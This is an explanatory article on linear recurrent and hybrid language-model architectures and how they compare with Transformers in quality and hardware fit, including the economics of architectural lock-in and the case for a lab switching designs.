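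Recurrent layers are weaker than attention layers at exact recall. An attention layer keeps every token's key and value separate, so it can put nearly all its weight on one token from 20,000 tokens earlier. A recurrent layer adds each new key and value to the same matrix. In Olmo Hybrid, each head's matrix has 96 key dimensions, so it can return exact values for at most 96 independent keys. With more keys than that, the value it returns for one key is mixed with the values for others.

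A network with many heads and layers can hold far more than this in total, but it still has to compress the text before the question arrives, and by then it may have lost the detail it needs. A small memory can hold the plot of a novel more easily than the contents of a telephone directory. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier research in which recurrent networks, including the newer linear ones, struggled with copying and recall for this reason.

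Hybrid models keep some attention layers for exact recall. A common ratio is three linear recurrent layers to one attention layer, which cuts the store of keys and values by about three quarters. The computation in the remaining attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length, so hybrids only raise the length at which long texts become a problem.

### A recurrence that trains in parallel

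Gated DeltaNet is the linear recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid and in several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each head has a memory matrix S. For each token, the network computes a query q, a key k of length one and a value v, as in attention. It also computes two numbers between 0 and 1: α sets how much of the old memory remains, and β sets how strongly the new token changes it. In the form that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses, the update is

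S(t) = α(t) S(t−1) + β(t) [v(t) − α(t) S(t−1) k(t)] k(t)ᵀ, with output y(t) = S(t) q(t)

Multiplying the memory by a key returns the value stored under that key. The bracket is the new value minus the one the memory currently returns, and the update adds a fraction β of that difference to the stored value. If the faded memory returns 10 for a key and the new value is 30, then β = 0.5 changes the stored value to 20, and β = 1 replaces it with 30. Simpler forms of linear attention only add new values, so outdated ones stay in the memory and interfere.

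Each memory depends on the previous one, as in an LSTM. But the formula only multiplies the old memory and adds to it, so a program can rearrange the calculation, which it can't do with an LSTM's nonlinear gates. The program divides the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens. Let S₀ be the memory at the start of a chunk, γ(t) the product of the fading factors from there to token t, and u(t) the correction at token t, which is β(t) times the bracket. Substituting the earlier updates into the later ones gives

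u(t) = β(t) [v(t) − γ(t) S₀ k(t) − Σ (γ(t)/γ(i)) (k(i)·k(t)) u(i)]

where the sum runs over the earlier tokens i in the chunk. The intermediate memories have dropped out. What remains is a set of 64 linear equations whose coefficients come from one matrix product of the keys with themselves, and a chip can solve them with further small matrix products. If the rows of Q, K and U hold the queries, keys and corrections, the outputs for the whole chunk are

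Y = Γ Q S₀ᵀ + (D ∘ QKᵀ) U

Here Γ multiplies row t by γ(t), D holds the ratios γ(t)/γ(i) with zeros where i is later than t, and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The second term closely resembles attention without the softmax, applied within one 64-token chunk. The program passes the memory from one chunk to the next, so a text of 8,192 tokens takes 128 sequential steps instead of 8,192, and the matrix units can do most of the arithmetic in each step.

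Merrill and colleagues use a variant in which the correction can overshoot and reverse the sign of a stored value. The layer can then track, for example, whether someone has pressed a switch an odd or even number of times. They argue that Transformers can't reliably represent this kind of tracking, because it needs more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers provides. If so, linear recurrent layers could improve learning as well as save computation.

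Another variant, Kimi Delta Attention, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It gives each dimension of the key its own fading factor, so part of the memory can fade while the rest stays. Mamba-2's designers gave up separate fading factors to get a simple matrix product. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to keep them by restricting the form of the update, so that it needs much less computation than the general version.

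### Comparisons from 2022 to 2024

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), the most systematic early comparison, compared ten architectures trained at a range of sizes, including several Transformer variants, convolutional designs, and MLP-Mixers, which have no attention. The best architecture changed with scale, so the one that does best in a small test might not be the best for a larger model.

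In image recognition, an older design, the convolutional network, caught up with the vision Transformer. A convolutional network calculates each output from a small patch of neighbouring pixels, using the same weights everywhere in the image. It can process all the patches at once, and software can express the work as matrix multiplication. Many researchers had believed that these networks fell behind vision Transformers once both had web-scale training data.

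In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on a very large set of labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v4 chips. After further training on ImageNet, a standard image collection, the networks matched the published accuracy of vision Transformers with comparable computing budgets. The best network classified 90.4 per cent of ImageNet images correctly.

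Because the budgets are measured in chip-time, the result reflects both how much a model learns per FLOP and how fully it uses the chip. The result suggests that the vision Transformer's apparent lead came largely from the compute and care people had put into it. The comparison is with published results, though, and exact recall over long distances probably matters less in a photograph than in a long document. On text, the LSTM was well behind even when researchers compared the models by number of operations.

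Waleffe and colleagues (2024) ran the first large controlled test of a hybrid language model in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a Transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two, each with 8 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid was more accurate than the Transformer on all 12 standard language tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the hybrid always led the pure Mamba-2 model but trailed the Transformer early in training. A shorter experiment could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about hybrids.

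### Larger tests of newer designs

Three later studies tested newer recurrent layers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) studied xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that has no attention layers. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, is a co-author. Zhang and colleagues compared a Kimi Linear hybrid with a Transformer that uses DeepSeek's latent attention. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, Ai2's open Transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers.

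| Rival design | Parameters | Training tokens | Held equal | Result against the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 hybrid (Waleffe and colleagues) | 8 billion | 3.5 trillion | Size and tokens | More accurate on all 12 tasks |
| xLSTM (Beck and colleagues) | 80 million to 7 billion | 2 billion to 2 trillion | FLOP | Lower loss at every budget |
| Kimi Linear hybrid (Zhang and colleagues) | 48 billion, 3 billion active | 1.4 trillion | Training recipe and tokens | 51.0 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU |
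| Olmo Hybrid (Merrill and colleagues) | 7 billion | Up to 6 trillion | Size and training speed, approximately | Same MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens |

Olmo Hybrid is the most informative of these about hardware fit because it comes close to a comparison at equal chip-time. The team adjusted the hybrid's dimensions to match Olmo 3's training speed, and in early tests it ran slightly faster. Relative utilisation was therefore close to 1, and any saving in tokens was also a saving in chip-time. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a net gain of a factor of about 1.5. It matched Olmo 3 on MMLU with 49 per cent fewer tokens, a factor of about 2.

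At the end of the main training run, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). After a further stage on selected data, it led in all five areas of the main test suite, including code. The comparison at that later stage is less clean because the team had doubled the batch size and filtered the data slightly differently.

Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention, which compares each token only with the previous few thousand, and the rest use full attention. The team replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet. The experiment therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet works better alongside full attention than a sliding window does. It doesn't show how the hybrid would compare with a model that uses full attention in every layer.

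The recall results call for the same caution, because Olmo 3, like the hybrid, uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. On RULER, which tests how well a model finds and combines details in long texts, the hybrid scored 92.8 and Olmo 3 scored 95.8 at a length of 4,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Both models had been extended to longer texts by the same method. Full attention in a quarter of the layers was enough to keep the hybrid's recall competitive with Olmo 3's.

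Beck and colleagues' study covers the widest range of compute, with 672 training runs between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. They counted attention's operations exactly, because the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token leaves out the operations that compare tokens. They explain xLSTM's lead by noting that the best xLSTM and transformer models had about the same loss at a given size, but xLSTM used fewer FLOP to mix information between tokens, so the same compute could train a larger model.

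This explanation suggests that the lead depends on text length and model width. Most of the runs used texts of 8,192 tokens. At that length, by Anthony and colleagues' formula, comparing tokens adds 33 per cent to the other arithmetic in a Transformer 4,096 numbers wide, but 5 per cent in one 25,600 wide. The saving could therefore be much smaller in very large models, unless developers also train them on longer texts.

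There are two other reasons for caution about xLSTM. Beck and colleagues trained both architectures with a recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favoured their own design. They also measured only loss, which averages over all tokens, so a model with slightly lower loss can still fail to retrieve a specific detail, such as a telephone number.

The generation tests used a single GPU. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM produced its first token in 30 to 50 per cent less time than a Transformer of the same size. After that, even the largest xLSTM took less time per token than the smallest Transformer. xLSTM's fixed-size memory should give it this advantage.

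Much of the gain in the *Kimi Linear* comparison seems to come from the particular recurrent layer. A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9, barely above the full-attention model's 47.2. Giving each key dimension its own fading factor raised the score to 51.0. Zhang and colleagues report that this second hybrid outperformed full attention on every task they evaluated, stored up to 75 per cent less data for past tokens, and generated text up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens. They were testing their own company's design, and only 3 billion of its parameters were active for each token, so the result needed confirmation at larger scale.

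### Which released models contain recurrent layers

Moonshot AI has since used the design in a much larger model, *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Of its 93 layers, 69 are recurrent layers that use Kimi Delta Attention, and 24 use full attention. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot said that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. Moonshot jointly credited the recurrent layers, another change to how layers connect, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods. No full-attention version of Kimi K3 exists, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from recurrence.

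Alibaba adopted Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in 2025 and has kept it in several later models. Nvidia has reduced attention further. Only 6 of the 52 layers in its Nemotron 3 Nano are attention layers, while 23 are Mamba-2 and 23 are mixture-of-experts, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) attributes the choice to the lower cost of generating text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model in the family, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for Transformers, evidently thinks hybrids run well on those chips too.

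These releases are evidence that hybrids work at scale, but they don't show how much better or worse a Transformer would have been, because the models differ in data, size and later training.

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as of 22 September 2026. Five contain linear recurrent layers. Three of these also use full attention, and the other two use sparse attention, which reads only selected earlier tokens. Of the six models without recurrent layers, only K2-Horizon uses ordinary full attention throughout. All eleven keep some way to retrieve individual tokens.

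In the survey's longer inventory, the share of designs that mix several mechanisms rose from 9 of 25 records in 2024 and 2025 to 17 of 27 in 2026. That count includes mixtures of full and sliding-window attention, so it overstates the spread of recurrence. Tan and colleagues selected the models by hand, and they warn against crediting a model's performance to its type of attention.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their newest proprietary models, so outsiders don't know whether these contain recurrent layers. The open models gpt-oss, from OpenAI, and Gemma 3, from Google, mix full and sliding-window attention. But a company's open model may differ from its best one, since the company would leave out improvements it wants to keep private. Statements about what "leading models" use therefore apply only to models with public designs.

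### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax gave up a hybrid after training one at large scale. Its models from early 2025 used a kind of linear attention in most layers, and *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes promising small tests with full attention in every eighth layer. M2, which followed in October 2025, has full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's main training run, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

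His main reason is that the loss of quality was hard to detect. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax developed new tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the team didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

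Software was the other problem. Many linear attention designs are limited by memory traffic even in training, Sun writes, so without very careful engineering they waste much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens. To get that saving in a commercial service, engineers had to solve three further problems:

- **Number precision.** A recurrent memory accumulates rounding errors from token to token, so storing it with fewer digits does more harm than storing keys and values that way. MiniMax had already run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning on an earlier hybrid.
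- **Reusing earlier work.** Many requests begin with the same text. With attention, a server can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where two texts diverge. A recurrent memory summarises everything so far, so the server can restart only from places where it saved a copy.
- **Speculative decoding.** To speed up generation, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects the third token, a server running attention simply discards the later keys and values, but a recurrent model also needs its earlier memory back.

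Sun considered all three problems solvable, and later work partly supports him. The SGLang project, which makes software for serving language models, describes a setup for Kimi K3 that manages both kinds of memory in one pool. The problems were mainly gaps in engineering, so they weaken the case for a hybrid in 2025 more than the case for hybrids in general.

The evidence on quality is harder to assess. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports tests of sliding-window attention, not linear recurrence. At 32,000 tokens, the sliding-window version and full attention both scored 99 on two RULER tasks. At 128,000 tokens, the sliding-window version fell to 72 on one of them, while full attention scored 90. On a test of translating an unfamiliar language from reference material in the prompt, the sliding-window version scored 45 and full attention scored 60.

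These tests also involved converting a model that had begun training with full attention. Sun's team found that many of the patterns used for retrieval had formed early in training and were hard to change later. A model trained with mixed layers from the start, like Olmo Hybrid, doesn't have this problem. The figures are therefore good evidence against switching an existing model to sliding windows, but weak evidence against hybrids in general.

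The multi-hop deficit is a more serious objection, because it concerned a linear attention hybrid and appeared only at scale. Kimi K3's performance suggests that the deficit isn't inevitable. MiniMax's earlier hybrids used full attention in about an eighth of their layers, while Kimi K3 uses it in about a quarter. Kimi's recurrent layer can also correct what it has stored, which MiniMax's simpler version couldn't. Either difference might explain the better outcome, but no published experiment has tested them separately. Without a full-attention version of Kimi K3 for comparison, a smaller deficit can't be ruled out.

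MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse attention rather than recurrence. Its M3 model of June 2026 has 57 sparse-attention layers and 3 full-attention layers, according to Tan and colleagues. In each sparse layer, a small extra calculation scores blocks of earlier tokens, and attention reads only the selected blocks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the method on a model with 109 billion parameters. At a million tokens, the method cut the attention arithmetic per token by a factor of 28.4 and preserved performance on most benchmarks, though a gap in long-text retrieval remained.

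Because sparse attention keeps the original keys and values, a server can still reuse them when two requests begin with the same text. The stored keys and values keep growing with the text, but the chip reads far fewer of them for each token. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* gives a claimed speed-up of 15.6 times over M2 for generation at a million tokens. So MiniMax wanted attention to take less computation, and it chose a method that changed less of the Transformer and the software around it.

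### Designs that have not had a large test

The successful rivals are also close relatives of the Transformer. Olmo Hybrid, Kimi Linear and xLSTM replace the part of a layer that passes information between tokens. They keep the blocks that process each position separately, which consist of the same large matrix products as in a Transformer. Even a perfect score would mostly show that one new component works in an otherwise familiar network.

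Designers also changed that component until it suited the chips. The first version of xLSTM, from 2024, had two kinds of recurrent cell, one of which had to calculate its memory step by step. The version that Beck and colleagues scaled up uses only the other kind, which trains in parallel. Mamba-2's single fading rate and Kimi's restricted update are similar compromises. Moonshot also had to write new kernels for Kimi K3, called FlashKDA, as codepointer describes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

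*Mamba-3* (2026), the latest version of Mamba, includes a variant that passes several inputs and outputs through the model's memory at once, which adds arithmetic without making the memory larger. During generation, the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while data loads, so the extra work adds little time, and the variant generates text about as efficiently as Mamba-2. It is slower to train, because arithmetic is more often the limit in training, but it predicts text better than the basic Mamba-3.

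Rival architectures that already run as matrix products can still gain from a closer fit to the chip. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) adapts Kimi's recurrent layer to Google's TPUs. In its tests on models with 6.5 billion parameters, 0.35 billion of them active, an unmodified Kimi hybrid was barely faster than full attention, taking 352 milliseconds per training step compared with 362. Two redesigned versions took 320 and 302, partly because they used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Perplexity rose from 18.6 to 18.8 and 19.1, but repeated runs of the unmodified hybrid varied by about 0.3, so the loss of quality may be small or even zero.

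The original Mamba is a partial exception to this selection for architectures that fit the chips. Its scan doesn't use the matrix units, yet Jamba, a hybrid from 2024, used Mamba in most of its sequence layers. But the scan still runs in parallel, and most of the arithmetic in the rest of the network was matrix multiplication. ParaRNN is another partial exception, though its designers also had to simplify their networks first.

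A recurrent network that must process text one token at a time costs much more to test at the same scale as a Transformer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For a Transformer at 40 per cent utilisation, that is roughly 177,000 hours on an H100, or $350,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. If the recurrent network ran at 0.15 times the Transformer's utilisation, in line with the rough estimate for a large LSTM, the same run would take 1.2 million hours and cost about $2.4 million. A poor result would be hard to interpret, because the design would not have had the years of tuning that Transformers have received.

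## Does concentrating on one architecture speed progress or slow it?

A design that runs slowly on today's chips is expensive to test, and few people will pay to make a design run fast before it has been tested. This makes it hard for other designs to replace the Transformer, even ones that might be better. It also keeps nearly everyone using the Transformer, so a single improvement to it can help most of the field.

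Concentrating on Transformers has clearly made them cheaper to train. Nobody knows whether it has made AI as a whole advance faster, because no experiment shows how quickly the field would have moved with more varied investment. The evidence consists of the history of chips and models, an economic theory of lock-in, and calculations of when a laboratory would gain by switching architectures.

### Which came first, the chips or the models

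Matrix hardware came before the Transformer, and chip features made for Transformers came only after it had succeeded.

In 2013, Google engineers worked out that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. They designed, built and deployed a new chip, the first TPU, in 15 months, and it was running in data centres by 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip's main part as a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers for matrix products. The chip only ran models that were already trained, and as of July 2016 the Transformer didn't exist yet. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simple stacks of matrix products, took up 61 per cent of the deployed chips, LSTMs 29 per cent and convolutional networks 5 per cent.

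The TPU suited some of these networks much better than others. Its peak was 92 trillion operations a second. One convolutional network reached 86 trillion, but the two LSTMs tested reached only 3.7 and 2.8 trillion, or 3 to 4 per cent of the peak, because they spent most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that four times the memory bandwidth would make the LSTMs about three times as fast, and that a longer design schedule would have allowed faster memory. Part of the LSTMs' poor fit therefore came from a hurried design, but even tripling their speed would have brought them to at most about 12 per cent of the peak.

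Nvidia announced the V100, its first GPU with matrix units, in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper appeared. At this stage, Vaswani and colleagues fitted the model to the hardware by choosing a form of attention that could use existing matrix multiplication code.

Google's workload then changed quickly, as Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, show. The figures are shares of the TPUs in use.

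| Type of network | July 2016, running models | April 2019, training and running | February 2020, running models | October 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because some cover training and others cover running finished models. A company can keep running an old LSTM for years after it stops training new ones, so the fall from 29 to 2 per cent partly reflects the change in what Google measured. Even so, Transformers made up more than a fifth of the work within two years of the paper that introduced them.

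Google began designing the TPU v4 two years before the 2020 paper on GPT-3, after the Transformer appeared but before the rush to build large language models. The chip included a special unit for recommendation models, which took up about 5 per cent of its area, but it also suited language models very well. Training for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM ran at 57.8 per cent of the chips' peak speed for 50 days, or about 46 per cent if repeated calculations are excluded. The designers credit the chip's general, balanced design. They add that hardware built specially for recurrent networks would have been little use once those networks lost popularity.

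Nvidia then added features for Transformers to its chips. In 2022, it announced the H100 with what it called a Transformer Engine, which switches between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers to speed up the matrix products in these models. Its later Blackwell Ultra chip doubled the speed of computing exponentials, which had become a bottleneck in the softmax.

### The hardware lottery

This history raises the worry that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this effect its name.

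Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had invented most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation and the convolutional network, but the field widely accepted deep networks only in the 2010s. Ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix products that neural networks need. Companies built special AI machines in the 1980s and early 1990s, but most were for logic programs, the favoured approach of the time. The popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic better than neural networks.

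Suitable hardware became available by accident, when researchers began using GPUs, chips made for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades. It doesn't show how much of the delay came from hardware, since the early researchers also had far less data and less computing power of any kind. The neglected idea also eventually succeeded in this case. We would have no such success to cite for ideas that suited neither the old machines nor the new ones.

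The Transformer doesn't fit Hooker's definition neatly. It suited the hardware, but it also needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM in small tests that counted operations equally. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that GPU economics made the Transformer the easy choice rather than the principled one. Seol relies mainly on a comparison with the varied structure of the brain and offers no experiment to counter the measured advantage. A stronger version of the worry is that a design nobody has developed would have beaten both the LSTM and the Transformer.

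Hooker acknowledges how difficult this is to test, because nobody can observe whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### How a lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a market can settle on the worse of two technologies even when every buyer chooses sensibly. He described the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, four journals rejected the paper over six years before he published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

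His model depends on increasing returns, meaning a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose research groups choose one after another between architectures A and B. For half the groups, A is worth 10 and B is worth 5. For the other half, A is worth 5 and B is worth 10. Each earlier adopter adds 2 to an architecture's value, because its tools improve and people learn how to use it.

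At first, each group chooses the architecture it prefers. If several groups that prefer B happen to arrive in a row and put it three adopters ahead, that lead is worth 6, which outweighs the other groups' preference of 5 for A. From then on, every group chooses B. If the two kinds of group are equally likely to come next, A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one of them has won after nine choices on average. Even someone who knew every group's preferences couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which the groups arrived.

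A small change to the example shows how the worse option can win. Suppose all groups have the same preferences, and A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 8 plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first group chooses A. For the second group, A is worth 11 and B is still worth 8, so it chooses A too, and so does every group after it. After 100 adopters, A is worth 110. B would be worth 308 if the same 100 groups had chosen it, but no group had a reason to choose B first. A small subsidy for B wouldn't change the next group's choice, because A is now worth 102 more.

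In AI, A could be an architecture that runs well on existing chips, and B could be one that would learn better after years of work on kernels and training methods. Arthur notes that expectations can make the problem worse. A researcher who expects the next generation of chips to favour Transformers has another reason to work on them now.

AI laboratories differ from the buyers in Arthur's model in ways that weaken lock-in. Those buyers choose once and keep what they have, and nobody owns either technology or can invest in it strategically. A large laboratory trains new models regularly and can choose again each time. It can also pay for B's early development itself, because it will get much of the later benefit. And it can combine the two, as the hybrid models do.

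Some economists would also want stronger evidence before calling this lock-in. A reference article on FindLaw reserves the term for cases in which a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching wouldn't cost much. The Transformer doesn't currently meet that test. Nobody has shown that a known and clearly better architecture is going unused, and developers adopted hybrids within a few years of the first good results. The risk in Arthur's model is harder to detect, because the better alternative is never developed far enough for anyone to know that it is better.

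### What the field gains from concentration

The most obvious benefit of concentrating on one architecture is shared tools. FlashAttention helped almost everyone who trained Transformers, and its developers had to write it only once for each generation of chip. If researchers had split equally among ten very different architectures, they would have needed ten such projects, each serving a tenth of the users.

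Researchers can also build on each other's results more easily when they use similar models and machines. A new training method tested on one Transformer, for example, has a fair chance of working on another. In Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe the optimistic view that standard hardware makes it fairer to compare ideas, because results depend less on who had the better implementation.

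Stable architectures also help chip makers, who have to plan years ahead. Hooker cites an estimate that a new chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, says that hardware takes two to three years to develop while algorithms can change in weeks or months. If the leading architecture changed completely every year, a chip maker could not safely specialise in any one architecture.

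Specialisation can bring large gains. Yazdanbakhsh's example from outside AI is Anton, a 2008 machine that only simulated the movement of molecules and did so about 500 times as fast as the ordinary hardware of its day.

But most of these benefits don't require everyone to use the Transformer. Engineers have put most of their effort into matrix multiplication, and any architecture that consists mainly of matrix products can use the results, which is why hybrids could catch up so quickly. An architecture that can't use matrix products gains almost nothing, so concentrating on this one operation probably excludes more ideas than concentrating on the Transformer does.

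### Claims about joint design

Co-design means designing a model and a chip to suit each other. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the strongest claims for it in a June 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He argues that doubling the efficiency of the model, the software and the chip separately would multiply overall efficiency by 8, but designing them together can multiply it by 100. He doesn't derive the 100, and he says the gains from the different layers are hard to separate, so the figure is best read as his way of saying that the effect is large.

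Patel says that DeepSeek shaped the experts in its V3 model for Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and those in V4 for Blackwell and Huawei's chips. He adds that Google's TPUs are excellent chips but run DeepSeek's models poorly, partly because their matrix units are a different size.

The first TPU paper shows how such a mismatch can arise. One of Google's LSTMs used 600 × 600 matrices. A 256 × 256 matrix unit has to process each matrix in nine blocks, and the matrix fills 61 per cent of their combined area. A 512 × 512 unit needs only four blocks, but the matrix fills just 34 per cent of their area. Each larger block takes four times as long to process, so Jouppi and colleagues found that the larger unit would take 32 microseconds, compared with 18 for the smaller one.

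DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 confirms that the company designed the model with its hardware in mind. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Connections within a server were about 3.2 times as fast as those between servers. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers and designed its communication kernels to match. This supports the general claim about co-design, but it concerns how tokens reach the experts, not the experts' shapes. The claim that DeepSeek chose those shapes for Hopper still depends on Patel's account.

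Another of his figures suggests that the fit between model and chip may be less narrow than he implies. In his firm's benchmark, Blackwell systems run DeepSeek about 30 times as efficiently as Hopper systems when engineers have optimised both. Peak matrix throughput and memory bandwidth per GPU each rose only about 2.5-fold between the H100 and Blackwell, so most of the gain probably came from shorter number formats, faster connections and better software. If the benchmark used V3, then a model designed for Hopper ran much more efficiently on Blackwell.

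Patel's account also describes a modern form of increasing returns. Many of the best open models come from companies that designed them for Nvidia's GPUs. Anyone who wants to adapt or serve those models has a reason to rent Nvidia's chips, even if AI systems can now write kernels for other companies' chips. As more people use Nvidia's chips, the next developer has a reason to design for them too.

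### What the field may lose

Capsule networks are a well-known example of an idea poorly suited to the hardware. Researchers proposed them in 2017 to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as their poor handling of rotated objects. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard, who found that the networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which made large tests expensive. Capsule networks may have been a poor idea anyway, but their slowness made that harder to find out.

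Researchers also change promising ideas until they run fast, as the designers of Mamba-2 and xLSTM did. Each change made sense on its own, but together they leave little evidence about the original designs. The Transformer's rivals can also look worse than they are because researchers have neglected them. The LSTM, for example, looked worse than it was until someone removed an outdated setting.

Hardware research can follow fashion in the same way. Jouppi and colleagues counted nine papers on neural network chips at a leading computer architecture conference in 2016. All nine dealt with convolutional networks, and only two mentioned any other kind. Convolutional networks were prominent in public competitions but made up 5 per cent of the workload on Google's TPUs.

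The possible loss is large because a better algorithm can speed up a task as much as decades of hardware progress. In Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg estimate that hardware became about 30,000 times as fast between the 1980s and 2020. They say that the k-d tree, a method for finding similar items in a large collection, sped up that task by a comparable amount. Such discoveries are rare, though. They cite data showing that only about 0.5 per cent of algorithms a year improved from taking time proportional to the square of the problem's size to taking time proportional to the size itself.

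The disagreement depends on how likely a wider search is to find a better design, and how much better that design would be. Suppose the field moved a tenth of its compute from improving Transformers to testing very different designs, and this had a probability p of finding a design with a net gain of 1.5 that the field would otherwise have missed. Expected effective compute would then be 0.9 × (1 + 0.5p) times the original amount, which is an increase only if p is above about 22 per cent. For a design with a net gain of 3, p would have to be above about 6 per cent.

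Nobody has a reliable estimate of p. Someone who thinks matrix products can express most useful ideas will put it near zero and see concentration as efficient. Someone struck by how long neural networks went without suitable chips will put it higher. Laboratories also don't put all their spending into one architecture. Patel says people in leading laboratories don't know which architecture they will use in a year and are pursuing many lines of research. A laboratory can use nearly all its compute on one family of models while its researchers test many others on a small scale.

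Researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms and software for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available. Useful methods would then be ready when the chips arrive, and manufacturers would have evidence of a market.

### When a laboratory should switch

For a single laboratory, the decision depends on the size of its training budget. Let S be the cost of training with a Transformer. A new architecture with gain g and relative utilisation r can reach the same result for S/(g × r), so it saves S × (1 − 1/(g × r)). Let K be the one-off cost of switching, including kernels, tests and new software for serving users, and p the probability that the new architecture works. Switching pays on average if

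**p × S × (1 − 1/(g × r)) > K**

With g = 3 and r = 0.5, for example, the new architecture saves a third of the budget. If success is certain and switching costs $50 million, a laboratory with a $1 billion budget should switch because it saves $333 million, but one with a $100 million budget shouldn't because it saves only $33 million.

The next table gives the smallest budget at which switching is worthwhile, with g = 3 and K = $50 million. All the inputs are illustrative.

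| Chance of success | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million | $150 million | $75 million |
| 50% | $600 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| 10% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

Better kernels raise r and make the first convincing test cheaper. If g × r is 1 or less, no budget is large enough. A smaller laboratory can also spread the cost over several training runs. Three runs of $100 million each would save $100 million in total, which is more than K.

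Growing budgets therefore weaken lock-in for the largest laboratories, because K stays the same while the possible saving grows. This argument assumes a laboratory discovers a failure before it spends much of S. MiniMax's experience suggests it may not, since the weakness in its hybrid became clear only at a larger scale.

If the chance of success is 50 per cent and the budget is $1 billion, the expected saving is $167 million, or $117 million after the switching cost. If a failed attempt also wastes 20 per cent of the training budget, the expected loss from failure is $100 million and the net gain falls to $17 million. If it wastes 40 per cent, switching loses $83 million on average. A larger budget doesn't help, because the possible waste grows with it. This risk gives large laboratories good reason to change one part of a model at a time, which is roughly what hybrids do.

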